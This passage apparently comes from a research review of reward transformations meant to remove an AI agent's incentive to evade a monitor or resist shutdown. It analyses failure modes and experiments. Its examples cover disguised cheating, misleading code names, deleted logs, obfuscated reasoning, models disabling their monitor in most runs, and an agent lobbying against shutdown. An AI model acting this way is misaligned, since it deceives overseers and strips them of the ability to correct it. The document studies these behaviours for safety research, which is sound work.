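A much simpler way to keep a monitor from influencing training is for the overseers to wait until training is over before acting on its reports. The agent then never loses anything by cheating openly, so it should form the same habits as it would without a monitor. Hudson thinks this would probably work for a model that does not understand its situation. A model that does understand might instead learn the goal of evading the monitor once overseers start acting on its reports, since no examples in training would count against that goal.

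With the transformed reward, overseers can act on reports during training, which produces the missing examples. Suppose the coding agent knows that a report will now get its code blocked. An agent that has learned to evade whenever overseers act on reports will disguise its cheating and earn 9, while one that has learned to treat reports as irrelevant will cheat openly and earn 11. The two goals now lead to different behaviour in training, and the second earns more reward.

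In July 2025, Hudson gave this argument limited weight for the near future because he was mostly sceptical that models of roughly human ability would have enough situational awareness to go wrong in this way. He sees the main benefit as practical, because developers can keep learning from episodes in which overseers intervened. Long tasks give a monitor many chances to intervene, and systems that keep learning while in use have to train under oversight. In an AI control setup, the monitor is most likely to intervene in unfamiliar situations, where the agent also has the most to learn.

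## When does this construction fail?

The transformed goal removes the reason to evade a monitor only if open behaviour is worth more than disguised behaviour once the agent has an override. In the coding example, the two values are 10 and 8, a margin of 2. An unreliable override, disguises that take little effort, or inaccurate value estimates can each reduce that margin to zero.

### An override that sometimes fails

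Suppose the override succeeds with probability $p$, and that whenever it fails the monitor reports the cheating and the developer's system blocks the code. Open cheating with an override is then worth $10p$. Disguised cheating is still worth 8 if the disguise always works, so the agent prefers it once $p$ falls below 0.8. More generally, for a task worth $V$ and a sure disguise that costs $c$, open cheating earns more only if

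$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{V}$$

The override has to be more reliable when the agent is better at disguise. If disguise lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 instead of 2, the override must work more than 99% of the time. Long tasks also require a more reliable override. If a cheat takes fifty steps and each needs its own override, overrides that each work 99% of the time will all succeed only about 61% of the time. Keeping that figure above 80% would require each override to work about 99.6% of the time.

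In his earlier post on corrigibility, Hudson replies that the prediction can also be conditional on the override succeeding. The reward for open cheating is then the value it would have if the agent successfully overrode the monitor, which is 10 again. He argues that this does not require the model to make predictions about strange circumstances, because the override is very likely to succeed anyway.

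The construction works well if override failures are rare or random. But if the override fails mainly when a senior engineer is also watching the run, then predictions conditional on success describe runs without her, and the agent will favour plans that work only when she is absent. The agent still has no reason to disguise what it does, but it becomes less useful. Developers may well want the override to fail when the stakes are highest, since few would let an agent cancel a report about something catastrophic. The model would then have few successful overrides to learn from in those cases.

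Conditioning on success does not remove the agent's reason to deceive observers whom the override does not cover. Suppose a customer reads the finished code and has a 30% chance of noticing an open cheat and rejecting the work. The agent can cancel the monitor's report but not the customer's complaint, so open cheating is worth 7, while a disguise that fools the customer is worth 8. The agent therefore disguises its code, and this may fool the monitor too. Hudson allows a similar gap in corrigibility by asking an agent to accept updates only from designated channels, because an agent that accepted shutdown from any source would be easy to manipulate. The agent still has a reason to resist updates from other channels.

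### Evasion that costs nothing

If disguise is free, open and disguised cheating both earn 11 when the agent accepts monitoring, so the transformed goal gives the agent no reason to prefer either. Hudson acknowledges this in a footnote about updates and concludes that developers should ensure an agent loses at least a little reward by disrupting the update system. This is feasible for monitoring equipment. If changing the monitor's settings takes one extra step, a discount factor of 0.95 lowers a reward of 10 to 9.5, which breaks the tie.

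Misleading wording is harder to penalise. A coding agent that stores the expected answers in a table can call the table "cached results" instead of "fake answers" without penalty. A developer who wanted to penalise misleading names would have to recognise them, which is the problem the monitor was supposed to solve.

When the options are tied, the agent's behaviour depends on habits it acquired elsewhere. A model that learned euphemisms in earlier training, when a monitor's reports lowered its reward, would have no reason to give them up. Hudson suggests that a model without a reason to trick its monitor might drift away from doing so, but it might equally keep the habit. He also cites a July 2025 Google DeepMind paper that found models struggle to evade monitors while performing at their full ability. Evasion therefore made those models perform worse, though he adds that this may be true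 only for now.

Some actions defeat a monitor and also help with the task. For example, the coding agent might delete logs that the monitor reads because freeing the disk space raises the value of its work from 10 to 10.5. The agent would delete the logs whether or not anybody read them, so its goal is still monitorable in Hudson's sense. Hudson recommends separate incentives for cautious actions to address the corresponding problem with shutdown.

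### Errors in the value estimates

Some estimation errors are harmless because the transformed reward uses the same estimate of $Q(s,a_0)$ whether the agent accepts monitoring or overrides it. If the estimate for open cheating is 4 instead of the correct 10, and the bonus for accepting is 1, the agent earns 4 for overriding and 5 for accepting, so it still accepts.

Errors that differ between base actions are more serious. If the model assigns a value of 8.9 to open cheating and 9.1 to disguised cheating, the agent disguises its cheating. This happens whenever the errors raise the value of the disguised action, relative to the open one, by more than the agent loses by disguising it.

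An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one that the model has overestimated. Suppose it compares one open cheat, worth 10, with a hundred disguised versions, each worth 8, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate among the disguised versions will average about 10.5, which is more than the open cheat is worth.

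Experience corrects some of these errors but not others. If the agent overestimates the value of a disguise, trying it brings the estimate down. But an estimate for open cheating that is too low can persist if the monitor always catches open cheating, because the agent learns the true value only when an override takes effect. Recording errors can also lower this estimate. If the training system records a quarter of blocked cheats as 0, instead of the value they would have had with an override, the estimate for open cheating falls to 7.5.

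A commenter on the corrigibility post raised a related safety concern. The method needs estimates of what happens when the agent rejects updates, and learning them takes many steps in an environment where the agent can reject updates. The commenter thought this was feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replied that developers could shorten the process by starting from a pretrained model that has already learned a lot about the world. He added that training any advanced AI outside a simulation is difficult.

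That reply is only partly convincing, because the overrides needed during training add a risk. If the monitor flags one action in a thousand and 1% of those flags are overridden, ten flagged actions go ahead in a run of one million. This hardly matters if the agent writes code in an isolated test environment, but it could matter a lot if the agent can move money. Training in simulation avoids this risk, but the values learned there may be wrong elsewhere, and small errors are enough to give the agent a reason to evade the monitor when disguise is easy.

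### Policies that choose by chance

The same commenter asked how the method would work with policy gradients, the family of methods developers use to train language models. These methods adjust the probabilities of actions rather than picking the action with the highest value. Hudson answered with the sampling scheme described in the previous section. For language models, he suggested a developer could also estimate the value of the state before and after the tokens that make up an action, without estimating each action separately.

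This answers the question of how to update such a policy. But when an agent chooses by chance, the size of the bonus matters after all. Developers often penalise a language model for moving away from its starting behaviour. With a standard penalty of this kind, the best policy for a myopic reward is

$$\pi(a_i \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a_i \mid s)\, e^{R_M(s,a_i)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Take $\beta = 1$ and a model that starts out equally likely to accept and to override. With a bonus of 0.01 it accepts monitoring about 50% of the time, with a bonus of 1 about 73%, and with a bonus of 5 about 99%. Hudson used fairly large bonuses in his own experiments in simple grid environments: 8 where reaching the target was worth 32, and 2 where each piece of fruit was worth 1.

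A larger bonus does not reduce disguise, because the agent receives it for both open and disguised cheating. With a gap of 2 and no initial preference, the agent still disguises about 12% of its cheating. If it started out twenty times as likely to disguise a cheat as to leave it open, it would still disguise about 73%. The developer could weaken the penalty, but the penalty usually serves other purposes, such as keeping the agent's language fluent.

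### Goals that refer to themselves or to the monitor

Hudson's theorem covers only basic goals, which place no value on what goal the agent has. The construction can fail for other goals, such as one that gives an extra reward of 3 at every step at which the agent still holds that goal. An agent with the transformed version holds a different goal, so any action that restores the original has extra value under the original. The transformed reward includes this extra value, so it gives the agent a reason to undo the transformation.

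Hudson states the monitorability transformation for any goal, but it appears to need a similar restriction that the original reward should not depend on what the monitor concludes. Developers could easily violate this by subtracting 3 points whenever the monitor rates the agent's reasoning as suspicious. If that rating still counts after an override cancels the report, open cheating falls to 7 and disguised cheating remains at 8. The developers would have to remove such penalties before transforming the reward.

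### Environments that react to the goal

Condition 1 in Hudson's paper is the assumption that the environment responds the same way to agents whatever their goals. Suppose two agents with different goals take the same action in the same situation. First, each outcome in the world outside their goals must have the same probability for both. Second, their chances of ending up with any particular new goal may differ only because one of them is more likely to keep its current goal.

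The proof that the transformed goal is corrigible uses neither part of the condition. Hudson needs the condition to show that the agent performs as well as before and has no reason to tamper with its own goal. Violations of the condition could help or hurt a corrigible agent. For example, a competitor who wants the coding agent's work stopped has more to gain from provoking false reports if everyone knows that the agent lets reports through.

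Hudson also points out that when outcomes depend on which goal an agent has, an agent with a different goal may do better by the original goal's standard. If customers share better documentation with agents that care about what the customer wants, an agent that cares only about passing tests may pass fewer of them. In that case, matching the original goal's performance is a weaker requirement than it seems.

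### Agents that do not reason causally

In the corrigibility post, Hudson assumes that agents follow causal decision theory, which means they compare actions by what each would cause and treat everything else as fixed. Two well-known alternatives do not treat everything else as fixed. An agent that follows evidential decision theory also counts what an action would indicate about the rest of the world. An agent that follows functional decision theory chooses as if it were deciding for every place where the same decision procedure runs.

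The earlier example of overwriting every value estimate with 1,000 shows why this could matter. A causal, myopic agent gains nothing from the overwrite, because the change comes too late to raise its current reward. A functional agent might reason that the same procedure also ran at earlier steps. If that procedure overwrites the file whenever it can, an earlier step has already done so, and whatever the agent does now earns 1,000. The agent might then favour a policy of overwriting the file, even though no single overwrite raises its current reward. Hudson does not give this example, but he names the reliance on causal reasoning as one of the two biggest limitations of his theory.

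The commenter argued that language models can adopt non-causal decision theories, and that reinforcement learning may encourage this because it adjusts a whole policy that the agent applies everywhere. Hudson replied that he expects training to select against non-causal reasoning. If it didn't, he suggested, developers could train models on examples of causal reasoning or include it in a model's written principles, though he worried that this would not be robust.

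The training method gives him some support because it compares actions sampled in the same state. If the file is intact, overwriting it earns less than submitting, and if it already contains the false values, both earn 1,000. Overwriting never earns more than submitting, so these comparisons do not reinforce it. A model could still pick up non-causal reasoning from its pretraining text and apply it in situations that training did not cover.

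### What counts as creating an agent

The other limitation Hudson singles out is that agent creation is not defined. The definition has to determine where the penalty for creating unmonitorable agents applies. If the coding agent finds a program that does the work of an unmonitorable sub-agent but falls outside the developer's definition, no penalty applies. The program is then worth 10, against 9 for a monitorable sub-agent, so an optimising agent prefers it and has a reason to look for such gaps.

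Hudson doubts that anyone will find a comprehensive definition. He is more hopeful that a model could learn the category from examples during training, and he would rather the learned category be too broad than too narrow. If the penalty covers a harmless script, the agent loses a useful tool, but its sub-agents remain monitorable.

A broad category would still miss agents that the coding agent did not create. The coding agent could send the work to another company's model, whose reports it has no power to cancel. Hudson has also argued for treating the whole matter separately, as part of the general problem of getting AI systems to explore safely and avoid irreversible actions. He expects neither agent creation nor decision theory to cause trouble until AI systems are well beyond human ability. The problem of existing agents could arise sooner, since a coding agent can already call an outside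 model.

### Flaws in the proof and doubts about training

Hudson's corrigibility paper passed peer review and appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, but the conference's page for it includes no reviews. Its acceptance is not a direct endorsement of the monitoring version, which Hudson published as a post in July 2025. The post had no comments on the forum LessWrong when a copy was saved in September 2025.

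Most of the problems above concern the proof's premises, not the validity of its steps. For example, Hudson assumes a perfect override in stating that the environment behaves identically after $a_0$ whether or not updates can take effect.

The formal definition also has a weakness. The transformed reward depends only on the state and the action, and its discount factor is zero. If one treats that reward as a fixed table of numbers, no change to the environment can alter which action earns most. Every goal of this form therefore counts as corrigible, and as monitorable under the analogous definition, including a myopic goal that gives a reward of 10 for disabling the monitor and nothing for anything else. To get an informative result, one has to recalculate $Q(s,a_0)$ for the altered environment, as Hudson's proof appears to do. Even then, the formal test alone does not guarantee that the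 agent avoids disguise. The agent avoids it because disguise reduces its reward and using the override does not.

Even a flawless proof would not settle whether training would give an AI the transformed goal. Hudson wrote that he was highly confident of his results within the model he defined, but only moderately confident that the model captured the relevant considerations. Trained models may not pursue reward at all, as the commenter also objected. Hudson argues that the properties behind corrigibility are at least present from the start of training. He suggests that a network needs some training signal to acquire long-term aims, so myopia is a reasonable default assumption, but he does not claim to be certain about what happens inside neural networks.

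The running example gives a better reason for optimism about myopia. Suppose the coding agent has finished its program, and submitting earns 10 while waiting one step earns 9.5. An agent that had learned to value later transformed rewards with a discount factor of 0.95 could collect a total worth 190 by waiting forever. Even with a discount factor just above 0.05, it would do better to wait one step and then submit than to submit immediately. But the training method rewards each action only for its own step, so it discourages waiting. A model that cared much about later rewards would tend to reveal this by stalling, and training would push against it.

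A model that understands it is in training could still submit promptly to protect a goal it had already acquired. Hudson therefore wants developers to apply the transformation as early as possible, ideally from the start, before the model can learn a goal it would protect. This conflicts with his suggestion that developers start from a pretrained model to make learning the values faster and safer. A model that knows enough about the world to predict what an override would achieve may also know enough to recognise that it is being trained.

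## What have experiments on rewritten goals found?

Hudson had no experimental results for the monitorability transformation when he published it in July 2025, and no one seems to have since published an experiment that trains a model on the transformed reward. The research nonprofit he founded, Principled Agents, plans to test safety properties by using them as reward signals, but he lists no test of monitorability in its late 2026 funding appeal. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, a post by one of its funders, the group is studying how to elicit predictions that cover only the outcomes relevant to a decision, and next plans to study incentives for reversible actions.

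The available evidence concerns the corrigibility transformation, which lets the agent refuse shutdown or a change of goal without penalty. Hudson tested it in two gridworlds, small simulated maps that an agent crosses square by square, and on language models that he told to pursue a transformed goal. The language models could switch off a monitor, so that experiment comes close to testing monitorability, although he presents it as a test of corrigibility.

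### Accepting shutdown

The shutdown experiment adapts a map from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. To reach its target, the agent must cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. Each tile has a button that disables it. Only one tile is a designated channel, and the agent can refuse shutdown from that tile without penalty. The agent is meant to disable the other tile, then cross the designated one and accept shutdown if the signal comes.

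Hudson compared five agents. The first was a standard actor-critic agent that earned 32 for reaching the target, with a discount factor of 0.95. The second and third earned an extra 2 and 128, respectively, for accepting a designated shutdown. The fourth could not refuse shutdown, and the fifth had the transformed reward. He trained each agent from 64 random seeds, then ran every trained network on four versions of the map, with both tiles active, only one or the other active, or neither active.

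The transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89.06% of runs (57 of 64) with both tiles active and in 92.19% (59 of 64) with only the designated tile active. These rates are about as high as they could be, because the signal comes only 90% of the time. No other agent accepted in more than 9.38% of runs. With both tiles active, every run of the transformed agent ended in an accepted shutdown or at the target, so it must almost always have disabled the undesignated tile, as intended. When the designated tile was off and no proper signal could arrive, the transformed agent reached the target in 100% of runs, and the agents that could refuse shutdown did so in 97% to 100%.

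The agent that could not refuse shutdown usually disabled the signal instead. It pushed the designated tile's button in 62.5% of runs with both tiles active and in 79.7% with only that tile active. With only the designated tile active, an agent that walks straight across has a 10% chance of collecting 32, which is worth 3.2 before discounting. An agent that pushes the button first is sure of the reward, but loses 5% of it for each extra step. After a ten-step detour the reward is still worth about 19, and pushing the button remains the better choice unless the detour adds 45 steps or more. Banning refusal did not remove the agent's reason to avoid shutdown, so it took a longer route to disable the signal. A coding agent that disguises its cheating because it has no override is in the same position.

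The comparison with the rewarded agents is less informative. An agent that gets a reward of 2 for accepting shutdown can expect a total of about 5 before discounting if it accepts and 32 if it refuses, so refusing served its goal better. With a reward of 128, accepting gives an expected total of about 118, so that agent should have accepted, and if no signal came, it should have stepped back onto the tile until one did. It learned to do neither, so its low acceptance rate reflects how little it learned in training and doesn't show what a well-trained agent would do for a large reward.

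The training procedure probably favoured the transformed agent. Every agent began with 512 demonstration episodes in which it always refused shutdown, followed by 1,024 episodes of its own. An agent could discover the reward of 128 only by accepting on the right tile when the signal came. The transformed agent earned its bonus at every step on which it was willing to accept, so it had many more chances to unlearn refusing. The demonstrations also contained plenty of data on what follows a refusal, which the transformed reward requires the agent to estimate.

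### Picking fruit under supervision

The other gridworld is the closest available test of whether an agent is indifferent to being watched. The agent earns 1 for each fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised, and the agent can see which. If it picks a supervised fruit, there is a 90% chance that overseers ask to replace its policy with one that picks only ripe fruit. When the agent moves to pick the fruit, it also decides whether to accept that change. The intended agent picks unripe fruit whether or not the fruit is supervised and accepts the change when asked, so its overseers see the unwanted behaviour and can correct it.

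Hudson compared the same five kinds of agent, this time with rewards of 1 and 64 for accepting an update. He first trained a network without update requests, then trained each agent from it for 16,384 more episodes. He repeated the process with 32 seeds and tested every agent on 1,024 random maps for up to 32 steps. Fruit covered 60%, 40% or 20% of the tiles around the trees. The table gives the average results per run for the three densities, in that order.

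| Agent | Ripe | Unripe, unsupervised | Unripe, supervised | Updates accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.09 / 8.29 / 8.12 | 7.87 / 8.06 / 7.91 | 7.82 / 8.04 / 7.93 | 5.1 / 5.0 / 5.1 |
| Cannot refuse | 5.44 / 5.35 / 4.66 | 5.15 / 5.00 / 4.28 | 0.33 / 0.53 / 0.72 | 30.0 / 47.9 / 64.5 |
| Large reward for updates | 0.89 / 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.43 | 1.07 / 0.98 / 0.82 | 96.4 / 88.0 / 74.4 |
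| Transformed | 0.90 / 0.93 / 1.31 | 0.43 / 0.47 / 0.81 | 1.09 / 1.09 / 1.06 | 97.7 / 98.2 / 95.0 |

The agent with the small reward behaved almost exactly like the standard one. The totals for agents that accept updates are low, apparently because they count only the fruit picked before the update, which usually came within about three steps.

When fruit was densest, the agent that could not refuse updates picked almost sixteen unsupervised unripe fruits for every supervised one. (Hudson's tables show that it avoided supervised fruit, although he writes that it avoided unsupervised fruit.) The agent continued the unwanted behaviour, but mostly where nobody would correct it. It avoided supervised fruit less strongly where fruit was scarce, presumably because it lost more by passing up a fruit there.

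The standard agent, which differed only in being able to refuse correction, picked the two kinds of unripe fruit in nearly equal numbers. This supports one step of the argument for the transformation, that an agent able to refuse correction without penalty stops making sacrifices to avoid it. The standard agent then refused about 95% of the time, which the bonus for accepting is meant to fix.

An agent that accepts every update request picks 1/0.9, or about 1.11, supervised fruits on average before a request arrives. The transformed agent picked between 1.06 and 1.09, so it accepted practically every request it received.

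It is less clear that the agent was indifferent to supervision. The two kinds of unripe fruit were equally common, so an indifferent agent should also have picked about 1.11 unsupervised ones before its update. The transformed agent picked 0.43, 0.47 and 0.81. It therefore seems to have favoured supervised fruit, by more than two to one at the higher densities. At those densities, its totals almost matched those of the agent with the large reward, which did have a reason to seek out supervised fruit. Hudson does not discuss this gap, which could come from errors in the agent's value estimates or from the way he counted the fruit.

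Hudson also reports a more direct measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two policies choose every action with the same probabilities. Of the five agents, the transformed one diverged least from a policy trained without update requests, so it came closest to ignoring supervision, though it probably did not ignore it completely. Overseers would much rather have an agent that is drawn to supervision than one that avoids it, but either response would count as a failure under his strict definition of a monitorable goal.

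Where fruit was plentiful, the large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation. Where fruit was scarce, the agent accepted an update in only 74.4% of runs, compared with 95.0% for the transformed agent. Hudson attributes this to the reward arriving too rarely for the agent to learn from it. Better learning might have caused a different problem, because an agent that earns 64 for an update and 1 for a fruit should ignore ripe fruit and head for the nearest supervised fruit. He reports that the agent often passed up a ripe fruit next to it for this reason, but notes in the appendix that it did not learn the full strategy.

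### Language models with a goal in the prompt

In *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson expected a test on language models to involve training them on a task with many steps, such as writing code. He worried that models were so poor at long tasks that even those with an ordinary goal might miss their chances to resist. The experiment in his ICML 2026 paper, in which models often disabled their monitor, instead gives models their goal in a prompt and has them write a single response.

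Hudson tested three models (GLM-5-Turbo, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) on the first 64 tasks in ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems with tests that models can pass only by cheating. A fourth model, Qwen3.5-122B, monitored their reasoning. Hudson warned the models in every prompt that their code would not run if the monitor detected an intention to cheat.

The baseline prompt set the goal of passing the tests without getting caught and gave the model no way to disable the monitor. A second prompt kept this goal but added a command that disabled the monitor. The prompt for the transformed goal also included the command, and told the model to think and write as though it would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". The table shows how often each model used the command and how often the monitor judged that the model had tried to obfuscate its reasoning.

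| Model | Disabled monitor, original goal | Disabled monitor, transformed goal | Obfuscated, original goal, no command | Obfuscated, original goal, with command | Obfuscated, transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 46.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

As the theory predicts, average use of the command fell from 73.4% to 1.0% with the transformed goal, but cheating did not fall. The models cheated in 92.2% of runs with the transformed goal, compared with 91.7% in the baseline.

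However, the fall in disabling is weak evidence for the transformation, because the prompt included an instruction not to disable the monitor, and the models may simply have followed it. Hudson did not test the original goal with the sentence "do not disable the monitor" added, which might have worked just as well.

The fall in obfuscation is more interesting, since every prompt recommended obfuscation. But the prompt for the transformed goal also left out the words about not getting caught. Removing those words might have been enough to make the models reason openly, and no prompt changed only this. The result also depends almost entirely on Kimi-K2.5, because the other two models rarely obfuscated under any prompt. Hudson believes Kimi-K2.5 did so more often because it was more capable and better understood that obfuscation would help.

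One result in the table fits the theory poorly. Being able to disable the monitor without penalty should remove the reason to obfuscate, just as being able to refuse without penalty removed the reason to avoid supervised fruit. But Kimi-K2.5 obfuscated slightly more often when it had the override command, even though it used the command in 87.5% of runs. Perhaps obfuscation carried no penalty, or perhaps the model followed the prompt's suggestion without working out whether it still needed to. The command alone did not make this model reason openly, and it improved only when the stated goal changed.

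The experiment shows that current models can understand a transformed goal from one sentence and act on it. The models treated cheating and evading the monitor as separate, although the original prompt had combined them in a single goal. A developer whose model follows its prompts could use such a prompt today with almost no extra work.

The experiment does not show whether a model could learn the same goal from rewards. The prompt states the desired behaviour directly, so nobody had to estimate what an action would be worth with an override, and the effect of errors in that estimate went untested. A model that follows the prompt is also already doing what its developer asks, whereas Hudson worries about a model that has acquired its own goal in training and might evade the monitor despite the prompt. He expects models to learn the transformation more robustly from training than from a prompt,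 but leaves this to future experiments.

### The experiment Hudson proposes

The test Hudson suggested in 2025 would address this directly. A developer would choose a task that a model can cheat at, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and train one model on it under the original reward and another under the transformed reward. The developer would then compare how often each model tries to evade its monitor. If the transformation works as intended, both models may cheat equally often, but the one trained under the transformed reward should do so openly.

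The comparison is informative only if the model with the original reward loses something when the monitor reports it. That loss would plausibly lead to evasion, since models in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) learned to evade a monitor that penalised them during training. Training two models from the same starting point is also practical, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) does so to compare a flawed reward with a correct one. Hudson's experiment would use the same flawed reward for both models and change only whether the monitor's reports affect how much reward a model receives.

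People who know Hudson's work disagree about how useful such experiments would be. In a comment on the Principled Agents funding page, Johannes Treutlein, a former coauthor, urged Hudson to try his ideas early on frontier models and realistic tasks, and wrote that Hudson was interested in doing so. Another commenter praised the work on corrigibility but doubted that applying the approach directly in reinforcement learning experiments made much sense.

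Hudson worried that the results might be weak. If current models do not understand that they are being monitored and that they could evade the monitor, neither model will do so, and the experiment will not show whether the transformation helped. He suggested that it might be easier and more useful to train models against the bad behaviour that a monitor catches, using several methods, and then measure how much each method taught them to evade the monitor.

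## Which other objectives remove the reason to evade oversight?

An agent has a reason to evade its monitor when $\Delta p \cdot L > c$, and Hudson's transformation removes that reason by setting $L$, the loss from an intervention, to zero. Other researchers have changed the calculation with objectives that compensate the agent for an intervention, ignore the agent's influence on the monitor's report, remove the benefit of long plans to escape oversight, or give dishonesty a penalty larger than the reward from any task. Most of this work concerns shutdown or reward hacking (earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want), so some of what follows adapts it to a monitor.

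### Compensating the agent for an intervention

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010. The designer adds a correction to the objective that compensates for any value the agent loses when someone intervenes. In the coding example, open cheating is worth 10 if nobody reports it and 0 if the monitor does. Adding 10 after a report makes open cheating worth 10 either way, so the agent has no reason to choose disguised cheating, which is worth 8.

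Nate Soares, Armstrong and two colleagues examined the idea in 2015 and set out five requirements that later work still uses. The agent should shut down on request, not prevent the request, not cause it, build only sub-agents that also comply, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. They also discussed how this kind of correction can reward manipulation.

The agent can exploit the payment if the designer sets it equal to the reward the agent could expect given that the monitor sends no report. Suppose the coding agent's program works half the time, for a reward of 10, and fails half the time, for a reward of 0, so the agent expects 5. The agent could write its logs so that the monitor becomes suspicious exactly when the program fails. The monitor then sends no report only when the program works, so the expected reward given no report rises to 10. The agent now collects 10 when the program works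 and a payment of 10 when it fails. It has doubled its expected reward by manipulating what the monitor believes, without improving the program.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, calculates the payment from the actual state of the world when the intervention happens. If the program is failing at that point, the payment is 0 and the agent again expects 5. In his setting, people press a button that replaces the agent's normal rewards with new ones, and at that moment the agent receives

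$$f_c(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x)$$

Here $x$ is the state at the moment of the press, $V_N(x)$ is the discounted future reward the agent could expect if the normal rewards stayed in force, and $V_S(x)$ is what it can expect under the new ones. After the press, the agent earns $V_S(x)$ from its work and $f_c(x)$ from the correction. These add up to $V_N(x)$, so the press doesn't change its total. Unlike Hudson's rule, this one does not require a myopic agent, and Holtman used a discount factor of 0.9.

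Holtman tested the correction on a simulated car factory. The agent running it earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people decide that petrol cars are harmful and press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can give up a tenth of a time step's production to lobby for an earlier or later press. If it doesn't lobby, people press the button after six of the factory's 25 time steps. Without the correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any power to cause one, and when lobbying was very effective, people never pressed the button. With the correction, it did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power he reports.

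Holtman also tried to remove the lobbying by adjusting the rewards by hand. The lobbying stopped when an electric car was worth exactly 2 after the button press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. A fixed reward for accepting interventions would have to be just as exact, so the agent calculates its own compensation instead.

Underestimates and overestimates both cause problems in that calculation. If the coding agent estimates the compensation for a blocked cheat at 7, it does better to disguise the cheat and get 8. If it estimates 12, it does better to provoke a report. Hudson's formula can also undervalue open cheating, but it never rewards provoking a report.

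The agent may also delete the correction if it is offered enough in return. In one of Holtman's simulations, a visitor offers the factory agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the correction from its reward function. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. After Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it refused until the offer reached 5,006 cars. He warns that such a large penalty could lead an agent to spend heavily on protection against remote dangers such as meteorites, and would make it easy to blackmail.

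Indifference also leaves ties between options, as Hudson's rule does when disguise has no downside for the agent. Holtman's agent was willing to disable the button when doing so raised car production by 1%, but left it alone when doing so lowered production by 1%. He recommends building the button so that tampering with it uses up substantial resources. Holtman proves that a fuller version of his design meets all five requirements in a large set of environments, but says he later found a case where an agent meets them and is still less corrigible than one would like.

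Laurent Orseau and Armstrong applied the idea to learning in 2016. Under some learning rules, an agent values a step using the action it actually took next. Suppose overseers make the coding agent abandon half of its programs in repository A, where a finished program is worth 10, and none in repository B, where it is worth 9. Under such a rule, the agent learns that work in A is worth 5 and moves to B, even if it doesn't know that overseers exist. Under Q-learning, a common alternative, the agent values a step using the best action it could have taken next, so it still values A at 10. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do, and they showed that Q-learning has this property under suitable conditions. The result concerns habits an agent learns from being interrupted, and it is less reassuring about an agent that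 already knows reports lead to interventions and plans around them.

### Giving no credit for influence on the report

A designer can instead leave the agent's influence on the monitor out of the objective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for parts of the world it calls "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what one wants from them and easy to do harm by manipulating them. Its main example is the preferences of a recommendation system's users. The paper does not analyse a monitor's report, but it mentions a similar case, a measure of the agent's performance that another agent relies on.

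They work with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from the agent's action through the things it affects to the reward. For the coding agent, the two main routes are

$$\text{action} \to \text{code} \to \text{reward} \qquad\quad \text{action} \to \text{report} \to \text{intervention} \to \text{reward}$$

An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. The coding agent benefits from lowering the chance of a report because the route on the right is such a chain. The designer therefore cuts the arrow from the action to the report. If the monitor also reads the finished code, the designer has to cut the arrow from the code to the report too.

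Cutting an arrow changes how the training system scores actions, while the real monitor goes on working as before. The system scores each action $a$ as if the report had been whatever a default action $\bar a$ would have produced. The objective is then the expected value of

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

where $U$ is the agent's total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the report under the default action. If the default is honest work that the monitor never flags, open cheating scores 10, disguised cheating 8 and honest work 6. If the monitor wrongly flags 30% of honest work, the scores fall to 7, 5.6 and 4.2. The order stays the same because the agent's choice no longer affects the chance of a report.

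The choice of protected variable matters. If the designer protects the monitor's on/off state instead of its report, the agent gains nothing by switching the monitor off, but it still has a reason to disguise its cheating. The agent is scored as if the monitor were running and reading, so open cheating scores 0 and disguised cheating scores 8.

To build the objective, a designer must know the paths by which the agent's action can affect the report, what the default action is, and what would have happened if the agent had cheated but the report had been the same as for honest work. Experiments generally cannot show that last outcome for effects that unfold over more than one step, because in a real run the same action produces both the code and the report. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rely on simulations or extra assumptions. Hudson's override avoids part of this problem because developers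 can observe what happens when the agent cancels a report.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate the protected variable. The most principled is to simulate a trusted policy, for example by running a trusted coding model on the same task and recording the monitor's reports. A designer could also use a rule for how reports usually arise, or fix the variable at a value such as "no report". The estimate must not depend on the action being scored, or the agent would again have a reason to evade the monitor.

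In a small test environment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10 but is blocked by a person, whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective gets no credit for moving the person, so it takes the long way. When Farquhar and colleagues made this agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, which raised its average reward to 1.43. A coding agent with this objective might likewise exploit a monitor that had broken down by itself, but it would have no reason to break one.

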